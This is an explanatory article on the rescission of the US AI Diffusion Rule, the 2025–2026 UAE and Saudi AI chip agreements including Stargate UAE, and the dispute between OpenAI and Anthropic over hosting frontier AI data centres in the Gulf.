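# AI lab leaders, the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule and the 2025 Gulf chip deals

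## The AI Diffusion Rule, what the labs said of it, and its rescission

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that the Biden administration issued on 15 January 2025, in its last days in office. It sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of advanced AI chips that the middle tier could buy. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. During the president's visit to the Gulf that week, the administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy American chips on a large scale.

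The heads of the leading American AI companies took different sides. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, brought the company into the Emirati project. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, opposed large AI data centres in the Gulf, but in July 2025 a leaked memo showed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had decided to seek investment from the region. These events involve three separate questions that are often conflated: whether to sell chips to Gulf states, whether to place the most powerful AI data centres there, and whether to take Gulf money. The Diffusion Rule governed chips and, through them, data centres, but not investment.

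### Export licences and the case for controlling chips

An export licence is the government permission a seller needs before shipping a controlled item to a given country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles US licences for AI chips. It may grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Its regulations set a "presumption of approval" for some destinations and a "presumption of denial" for others, so exporters know in advance how it is likely to decide.

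Companies train an AI model by adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, against very large amounts of data. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule itself, argues that a rival can often read about or reverse-engineer a model's other components, but cannot produce the weights without the chips. Officials feared that the most capable models would help people to make chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance, and would speed up military planning.

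BIS first restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 contains China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Group D:4 covers countries that raise missile-technology concerns, and it included the UAE. The legal effect of the rescission depends on these groupings. The earlier controls covered even small shipments to destinations of concern, and the Diffusion Rule extended controls to large shipments to nearly all other countries.

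### Tiers, caps and exceptions

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement depending on the destination. The top tier was the United States and eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally import chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. For the bottom tier, the rule kept the strict existing controls on Macau and the countries in group D:5, which includes China. Every other country was in the middle tier, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia but also Poland and Switzerland.

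BIS set the middle-tier cap in "total processing performance", a measure of computing power summed across chips. Each country could have 790 million units installed through the end of 2027. BIS would presume approval for exports within the cap and refuse those above it. The rule also let any one buyer take 26.9 million units a year without a licence. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued with the rule, put that allowance at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. That works out to about 15,800 units per chip, which corresponds to Nvidia's H100. At that rate, the country cap equals 50,000 chips, the same number that the White House published.

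But 50,000 was never the most that a middle-tier country could host. There were several other routes.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | In H100s, roughly | Counts against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million units | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences, per country through 2027 | 790 million units | 50,000 | Yes |
| The same, after a government agreement | up to 1.58 billion units | 100,000 | Yes |
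| Approved national operator, per company per country by 2027 | 5.064 billion units | 320,000 | No |
| Approved operator from the US or an allied country | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one country | Depends on the company | No |

The last two rows mattered most for anyone planning a very large site. An Emirati company that passed a security review by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have installed up to about 320,000 H100s in the UAE by 2027, and several such companies could each have done so. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a BIS question-and-answer document, confirmed that these allocations sat outside the country cap. BIS sized them to keep each operator about twelve months behind the largest training clusters. An American cloud company with approved status could also have built in the UAE, but it would have had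 to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than a quarter outside the allied group. The rule therefore allowed large sites in the Gulf but set conditions on who built them, how secure they were and how much computing power they held.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished ("closed") model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, with a presumption of denial outside the allied group. Companies based in the US or an allied country could still store such weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. BIS exempted models with published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published one, since nobody would gain by stealing the weaker model.

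### What the labs asked for

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and BIS accepted comments until the same date. In March the companies also sent recommendations to the White House, which was drafting a national AI Action Plan. Fortune (2025) compared them and reported that the big AI companies all wanted the rule revised, though in different ways.

Writing for OpenAI on 13 March, Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, proposed keeping the rule's three tiers but moving many more countries into the top one. To qualify, a country would have to commit to "democratic AI principles", meaning the use of AI to promote its citizens' freedoms, and present a fairly low risk of chips being diverted to buyers not allowed to have them. The middle tier would shrink to countries with a record of failing to stop diversion, where buyers could still import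 chips if they had top-tier security and some extra safeguards. China and other embargoed countries would remain barred.

Lehane also asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute", meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI. The request appears under the top-tier heading, but the rule set no such caps for that tier, so the request makes sense only if it applied to countries newly promoted to the top tier or also covered the middle tier. Lehane named no candidates for promotion. It is far from clear that the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both ruled by powerful monarchies, could have passed a test of citizens' freedoms.

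Anthropic wanted the rule kept and tightened. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS on 29 April, the company said it expected that extremely powerful AI could arrive by 2027, so controls would matter most over the next two years. It argued that computing power was China's main bottleneck, and cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese labs threefold. It also argued that because chips and electrical grid equipment were scarce, a large data centre built abroad would displace one in America, and that the caps would shift construction back to America.

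The company made four main requests:

- BIS should not pause the rule while revising it, because Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips.
- BIS should lower the 1,700-chip allowance, which let through orders worth about $40 million without review.
- The government should give BIS more money for enforcement.
- Middle-tier countries with sound security should be able to earn more chips, for instance by signing agreements against smuggling.

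Anthropic was specific about the last of these. Before a country at high risk of smuggling could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies, it would have to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and remote Chinese use of the chips, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. A Gulf state could in principle have met these conditions, so Anthropic was not asking for a ban in April 2025.

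The evidence on smuggling in Anthropic's comment is uneven. One case concerns 53,000 chips worth $12 million that passed through South Korea. At about $230 each, they cannot have been top AI chips, since Anthropic's own figures put an H100 at over $23,000. Another case, in which processors were hidden in a fake pregnancy belly, involved Intel desktop parts, judging by the title of the news story Anthropic cites. The Singapore case is much more relevant. Prosecutors there alleged a $390 million scheme involving servers with Nvidia chips, which Anthropic describes as bound for the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

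On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, already spoke of the rule as on its way out and asked each of the four witnesses what should replace it. In a recording on Dailymotion, Altman replies "I also was glad to see that rescinded" and then agrees that "there will need to be some constraints". In eight weeks, OpenAI's stated view had moved from amending the rule, its written position, to welcoming the rule's end, with some lighter control in its place.

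At the same hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for the rule to be reformed by removing the quantity limits on middle-tier countries, according to a summary by Tiber Creek Group (2025). The chipmaker Nvidia opposed the rule. In a reply to Anthropic, an Nvidia spokesperson pointed to China's many AI experts and said that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Times of Ahmedabad, 2025).

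### The rescission and its legal effect

BIS announced the rescission on 13 May, two days before exporters would have had to comply, so the caps never bound anyone. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation by imposing new requirements on companies, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The Commerce Department had already called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" in an email quoted in The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*, and had promised a simpler one.

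In three pieces of guidance issued with the announcement, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaching American export controls. It also warned about the consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models, and advised exporters on how to spot diversion.

"Rescission" is a loose word for what followed, because the rule's text stayed in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* recorded that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, said it would formalise the change in a later notice, and promised a replacement. In July 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS acknowledged that the regulations still contained the worldwide licence requirement. It said it was enforcing the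 requirement only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except some that it also lists as close partners, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked on 26 August 2026 still included instructions for calculating applicants' totals for a country "subject to a per-country TPP allocation". A future administration could presumably revive much of the scheme by withdrawing the non-enforcement policy, without writing a new rule.

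The rescission's practical effect depended on the country. Poland was not among the eighteen allies and not in any of the three D groups, so from 15 May 2025 large orders from Polish buyers would have needed a licence and counted against a cap. After the announcement they faced neither. The UAE was in D:4. Chips for the UAE had needed a licence since 2023, would have needed one under the Diffusion Rule, and still needed one after BIS dropped it. The rescission did end the UAE's cap, so BIS no longer had a published number above which it would refuse. BIS could now approve very large Emirati purchases, but doing so took separate decisions. It did not let the Emirati government and a list of named companies receive such chips without a licence until July 2026.

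Saudi Arabia appears to have been in the same position. BIS has also listed it in D:4 for years, which would mean a licence requirement before and after May 2025. The July 2026 change applies only to the UAE.

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also left some exporters unsure which requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026, in response to companies' questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country still needed a licence. That requirement dated from November 2023, and the Diffusion Rule had only moved it to another section, so not enforcing the newer rule did not cancel it. BIS presented this as a clarification. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to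 buy* described it as closing a gap, and cited a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese firms had been buying through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One unnamed source guessed that the quantity was perhaps hundreds of thousands of servers. If that is roughly right, Anthropic's worry about third countries was better founded than some of the examples it chose.

By late August 2026, the promised new rule had not replaced the old text. In an undated letter, Senators Warren and Rounds asked that the "upcoming rule" keep most of the computing power for training frontier models in the United States and impose strict security on data centres abroad. Both were aims of the old rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing. In May 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) had described other options for the administration, including repealing the rule without replacing it and bargaining country by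 country, with chips as leverage in wider negotiations. The administration took the country-by-country approach in the Gulf.

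## The UAE and Saudi chip agreements and Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced the rescission, the presidents of the United States and the UAE unveiled plans for the UAE–US AI Campus, a ten-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres. A gigawatt is one billion watts. Developers measure data centres by the power they draw, because electricity largely determines how many chips a site can run. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and brother of its president, controls G42.

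### The terms of the UAE agreement

Alongside the campus, the two governments set up a framework called the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the governments reserved the campus's computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rent out computing power on a very large scale. The UAE promised to prevent the chips from being diverted, and both governments agreed to tighten checks on who uses them.

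Reuters reported at the time, citing unnamed sources, that the preliminary terms would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About 100,000 of these would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, still lists the reported allowance as 100,000 chips a year for "G42 and/or Oracle", leaving unclear whether one or both companies hold it.

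In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials call these investments "matching". If that means a dollar in America for each dollar spent at home, the campus's first gigawatt alone would commit the UAE to investing $30 billion, using Reuters' figure for its cost, or $38 billion, using Epoch's.

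### Stargate UAE

That first gigawatt is Stargate UAE. Stargate is a venture by OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build data centres in the United States, and the Emirati site was its first abroad. OpenAI named G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published on 22 May 2025, and said it expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. It also announced that the UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites.

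The Emirati company G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it under the plan announced in 2025. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking equipment. Epoch thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI uses them to run its models.

OpenAI also said that the UAE would become the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide". Some news outlets reported this as a free ChatGPT Plus subscription for every resident, which OpenAI had not promised. The company described the deal as the first under OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping governments build AI infrastructure in coordination with the US government. It said it wanted ten such partnerships in the programme's initial phase.

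Epoch projects that the full gigawatt will hold about 2.02 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a middle-tier country was 50,000, so this one site would hold about 40 times the basic cap for the whole UAE.

That ratio overstates the change in policy, because the rule's exceptions allowed much more than the cap. Epoch estimates 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first 200 megawatts, which would have fitted within the roughly 320,000 allowed to a single approved national operator, if G42 had become one. The full gigawatt would have required more than six such operators or, under the 7% limit, an approved American owner with about 29 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

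### The Saudi agreements and the first licences

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up an AI company called Humain in May 2025, just as Trump arrived in Riyadh. Nvidia agreed to send Humain 18,000 GB300 chips, then its most advanced product, as the first part of a much larger order. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, announced a joint plan with Humain worth up to $10 billion, and Amazon and Qualcomm also signed agreements with the company.

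By November the plans had grown. *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, a Particle.news digest of press reports, describes plans for about 600,000 Nvidia chips across Humain's projects and for AMD chips that could need up to a gigawatt of power by 2030. Elon Musk's xAI was to be the first customer of a roughly 500-megawatt Saudi data centre.

These plans required export licences, which the May agreements did not grant. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce was holding back on the Emirati purchases because officials feared that chips sold to G42 could end up in China. G42 had worked with Huawei and other Chinese companies but cut those ties to secure a Microsoft investment in 2024. American companies got their licences sooner. Microsoft said that Commerce had approved shipments to its own Emirati data centres in September.

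G42 and Humain did not receive approval until 19 November, the date given in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). Each could then buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", without listing them, and said that BIS would monitor compliance.

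These quantities were small compared with the plans. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of its reported allowance for one year, and Humain's were about 6% of the 600,000 it had talked about. The department was evidently willing to let both companies start, but it kept the power to decide on each further batch.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

Eight months later BIS gave up most of that control over the UAE. A new rule, effective on 10 July 2026, moved the country out of group D:4 and into A:5, a group of close American partners. Under the enforcement policy that followed the rescission, the move alone would have freed almost every buyer in the UAE from the chip licence requirement. BIS therefore wrote an exception that keeps the requirement for the UAE and then listed who escapes it:

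- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud-computing company Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

This list suits shipments to Stargate UAE because it includes G42, Oracle and OpenAI. Anthropic is not on the list, and BIS did not explain how it chose the eight American companies. Any company left out can apply, and the Commerce Secretary is due to decide within 30 days. The omission may matter little in practice, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which can both now bring chips into the UAE without a licence.

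The Federal Register notice sets no limit on the number of chips and no security standard for the data centres that receive them. In November, the government had counted G42's chips and attached conditions to them, but by July it had stopped counting. General prohibitions on dangerous end uses and barred buyers still apply.

Approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027. BIS said that if the two have not become American companies by then, they will have to reapply to keep it. The notice does not define what would make G42 an American company. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, cites a Bloomberg report that executives at G42, which is central to the UAE's national AI plans, have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that such a sale could be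 read as a way to keep access to chips as well as to raise capital.

The American gain from the July rule is disputed. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the relaxation significant and the benefit to the United States unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the rule by citing the military partnership, the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran that year) and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. The bureau added that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its May 2025 promise of matching investment, so it announced nothing new on the economic side. The UAE's support in the war was new, and it probably explains the rule's timing better than anything to do with AI.

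Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the criticism as inaccurate and argued that raising the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

### MGX and World Liberty Financial

In its July notice, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications to send chips and servers to the UAE that involve MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed technology investment firm, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. This statement drew a charge of corruption. MGX still needs licences.

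MGX had also paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty Financial, a company tied to the president's family (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer holds safe assets in reserve against the tokens and normally keeps the interest. At a yield of 4%, $2 billion of USD1 would earn World Liberty about $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

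The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to a larger payment, $500 million for 49% of World Liberty, days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. World Liberty denied that the deal was connected to chip policy, and Trump told reporters he did not know about it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, condemned the July rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it and the risks to national security.

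The sequence of events justifies the demand for testimony. The man who controls G42 and chairs MGX reportedly bought nearly half of a Trump family business, and the administration then approved his companies' access to chips on terms that its predecessor had not offered. No public evidence shows that the money bought the decisions. The war could also explain the country's upgrade, and American technology companies gained from the rule too. But neither point explains why a sentence in the notice singles out MGX, an investment firm, and the notice gives no specific reason for it.

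### Humain since the first licences

Saudi Arabia has had no such upgrade, so Humain still needs licences. The company is also short of state money. The Public Investment Fund has told its companies to draw less on it, Hancock reports, and Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has spoken of listing in Riyadh and New York by 2029, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) notes that the company has set no definite timetable. Humain is also seeking $2.5 billion from investors for new data centres, and in November 2026 it signed $667 million of financing deals with the Saudi infrastructure fund Infra, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

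Soliman sees the search for outside investors as both a way to pay for construction and preparation for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. Amin also plans a venture fund of $10 billion or more that will back only AI companies willing to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom.

Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. In early 2026, all the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a total capacity of 467 megawatts, about a quarter of Humain's 2030 target.

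The latest firm step is much smaller. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity, of which an unnamed American customer will take 50, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts that at about 27,000 chips, with the first installations due before the end of the year. With the 18,000 chips in the original Nvidia order, the total would exceed the 35,000 that Commerce authorised in 2025, so Humain would need further approval to install them all, unless it already has it.

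### The Iran war and the state of the site

The war that helped the UAE gain its new export status also put the campus at risk of attack. After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

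In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters the map's location was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

Reuters reported on 11 September, citing six unnamed people, that the UAE was revising the whole project. It would probably spread the data centres across the country instead of building a single ten-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defences and underground construction, and might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The first gigawatt would go ahead at its existing site, with added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that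 the project's details were under "continuous review", which does not contradict the report. OpenAI spoke of "good progress". Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion, or how it would affect costs and dates.

OpenAI has continued to make deals in Abu Dhabi despite the danger. In *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Lee (2026) reported in early November that the company had signed a series of agreements with the emirate's government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

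Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the two buildings meant to house the first 200 megawatts were complete. A finished building still needs servers, power and testing before it can operate. On 18 November Epoch listed the site's current capacity as zero. It expected both buildings to be operating in December, but it based that forecast on satellite images from November 2025 and on the progress of a similar data centre, itself more than a year late, in the emirate of Ajman. The construction deadline that OpenAI announced in 2025 has more or less held, despite a war, but it is unconfirmed whether any chips are running.

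The other 800 megawatts are much less certain. Epoch's images showed no clear sign of work on further buildings. Its median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028. That date assumes that work on eight more 100-megawatt buildings would start within several months of December 2025, two months before the war began, and that each building would take about a year and a half.

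## The dispute over placing AI data centres in the Gulf

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a Gulf state should host the chips that train or run the most capable AI models. Hosting chips is separate from selling AI services in the Gulf, which a company can do from a data centre in Texas, and from taking Gulf money, which it can spend at home.

OpenAI has pursued all three in the UAE. Stargate UAE is a case of hosting. The company's November 2026 agreements in Abu Dhabi are sales of services, for uses ranging from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Lee reported that regional funds were discussing a new OpenAI financing round, which would supply money. In principle, neither the services nor the financing requires chips in the UAE.

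Anthropic has taken Gulf money while opposing large Gulf data centres, which some critics call a double standard. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) attacked the company for warning against authoritarian AI without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. That criticism concerns money and influence, and does not show that Anthropic is wrong about where the data centres should go.

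### Training a model and running one

Training produces a model's weights, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that inference benefits from being near users, because distance adds delay, while training is much less tied to a location. OpenAI's statement that Stargate UAE could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population, was an argument for doing inference in the Gulf.

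The gain in speed is small, though. A signal in optical fibre covers 2,000 miles in about 16 thousandths of a second. A round trip from the Gulf to the eastern United States takes a little over a tenth of a second, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to write its answer. Some governments require companies to keep data inside the country, which is probably a better reason to serve users from nearby.

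Training and running a model both put its weights at risk, because the chips need a copy of them to do either. A training site may also hold the training data and the software that the company uses to make its next model. Someone who stole from a site that only runs models would get a finished model, but not the data and software used to improve it.

This division is less firm than it sounds. The same Nvidia chips can do both jobs, so an operator could switch a cluster from one to the other. Brookings also counts the inference researchers use in their experiments as part of developing frontier models.

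### The case for hosting

Altman's best-known defence of the Gulf deals is a reply on X to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In May 2025 Sacks wrote that he was "genuinely perplexed" by criticism of the deals. Altman replied that they were "an extremely smart thing for you all to do" and that he was sorry "naive people" were complaining, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman defends Trump's AI chip deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia*. One critic, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said there was no clarity on how the Emirati and Saudi governments would keep the chips from the Chinese Communist Party, a concern Altman's post did not address.

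Sacks, his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan and other OpenAI executives supplied more of the argument. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Countries that cannot get American AI technology will buy it from China.
2. The Gulf has electricity and capital that the American build-out needs.
3. Gulf investment in return for chips will add to data centre capacity in the United States.
4. Licences, inspections and American operators will keep the chips out of Chinese hands.

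If all four are true, hosting strengthens the United States.

At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that if the whole world were using Chinese technology in five years, one could assume China had won the AI race. He compared the Gulf partnerships with those that helped Microsoft and Intel dominate desktop computing in the 1990s (Combs, *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made a related pitch to governments at a forum in Malaysia, saying that "infrastructure is destiny" and promising that OpenAI would provide the engine while countries steered (Schwartz, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, 2025). In Abu Dhabi the government in charge would be a monarchy, which fits awkwardly with OpenAI's description of the programme as "rooted in democratic values".

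One objection is that China has few chips to sell. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* points out that China cannot make enough for itself, so sending chips to the Gulf would leave it with fewer at home. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

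Defenders of the deals can reply that shortages end, and that customers who build on one country's technology tend to stay with it. Anthropic accepts much of this. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread across poorer countries, running cheap models on older chips. Anthropic also wants Washington to promote exports of American AI to keep China from gaining those customers. But in that scenario, China has chips to spare only because its own labs use smuggled, licensed or rented American ones. The argument that customers tend to stay therefore supports selling moderate amounts of American technology to many countries much more than it supports a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which Huawei could not have equipped in 2025.

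**Power and capital.** Sacks said that Emirati data centres could take some of the energy burden off the United States, and the argument has some merit. In interviews with The Cipher Brief, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) discussed the energy and permitting limits on American construction. Brookings reports that some American counties have since halted new data centres and that several states are considering doing so. The news site Transformer credits the Gulf with plentiful resources, experienced builders, lighter permitting and governments eager to invest.

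Yet the UAE's head start was never large. Leber and colleagues put the average time to connect a 100-megawatt data centre at about 22 months in the UAE before the war with Iran and two years in the United States. If the war adds six months, as they assume, the UAE falls four months behind. They also assume that construction costs other than computing equipment rise by 10% and that war insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year, in which case a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. American opposition to new sites could turn the comparison back in the UAE's favour, but speed is no longer a good general argument for building in the Gulf.

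Capital is different, because it can travel. A Gulf fund can pay for a data centre in Ohio.

The United States could also build more data centres in allied democracies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that democracies should pool their capacity, because the countries that host the new data centres will shape how the world uses AI. These allies would start with little capacity. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

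Krishnan said the Gulf partner would have to build a megawatt of data centre capacity in the United States for every megawatt in the Gulf, according to TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025). For the full campus, that would mean 5 gigawatts in the United States.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* that such pledges often include projects already under way and that the totals tend to prove smaller when examined. Leber and colleagues report that the Commerce Department authorised sales only after pushing the UAE to keep its promises. In March 2026 the Emirati ambassador wrote that the country's $1.4 trillion investment plan for the United States would stay on track.

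But investment adds capacity only if it pays for something that nobody else would have built. In 2025 the American companies had trouble getting chips, grid connections and permits, and Emirati money does not directly solve any of those problems.

Sacks has repeatedly said that critics talk about AI chips as if they could be smuggled like diamonds in a briefcase. In July 2025 he argued that the newest systems are closer to mainframe computers and that inspectors can easily count them (Combs, *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'*, 2025). This argument is stronger for chips installed at a large, known site than for chips in transit. In March 2026 the Justice Department indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over an alleged scheme to divert American AI servers to China. Anthropic puts the servers' value at $2.5 billion. According to Brookings, standalone chips such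 as the H100 are small enough to smuggle.

That same month Sacks also argued that Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centres if they were serving China. Combs (2026), in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*, quotes him calling the fears of diversion "bogus". But the data centres that Iran hit belonged to Amazon, and Iran's choice of targets is no evidence of who might rent or resell the chips that G42 buys.

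Remote access is harder to police because nobody has to move a chip. The *Financial Times*, cited in Anthropic's paper, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law covers the sale of the chips but not their use over a network. G42's history makes officials wary. It once held a stake in ByteDance, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE*.

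Krishnan said the UAE agreement would block access from countries of concern. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favoured narrower limits, which would stop Chinese customers from training advanced models or doing military work but let them buy ordinary cloud services. They thought a total ban would split the internet further and push those customers towards Chinese suppliers.

Either policy needs a means of enforcement. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the best was the threat to refuse future licences, because AI chips need replacing every three to five years. The administration could make that threat to G42 until July 2026, when it exempted the company from the licence requirement. Leber and colleagues point out that the limits on Chinese remote access were conditions of the licences, so those limits ended too. Sacks's case that the chips were secure was reasonable while the government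 was inspecting and licensing them, but his own administration then removed much of that oversight.

### Anthropic's case against hosting

Anthropic objects to large data centres in the Gulf because of what they could become. Amodei put the argument briefly in the leaked memo of July 2025, and it runs as follows:

1. AI may become the most powerful technology in the world.
2. Whoever holds its supply chain, including the chips and data centres, can gain military advantage or leverage over other countries.
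3. Authoritarian governments would use that power to repress people at home and put pressure on democracies.
4. Democracies should therefore avoid handing them the supply chain.

Anthropic's argument depends on a forecast of how powerful AI will be, and a sceptic could reject the whole argument on that ground. The other side of this dispute cannot consistently do so, since Sacks defends the deals as a way to win an AI race with China. Anthropic's paper also offers evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. A government with sole use of such a model could have exploited the flaws instead.

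Hosting data centres may not give a country control of the AI supply chain. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei concedes that large data centres let a country run frontier AI but not advance it. The UAE would also struggle to find the people to advance it. Leber and colleagues cite one estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce studied in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States.

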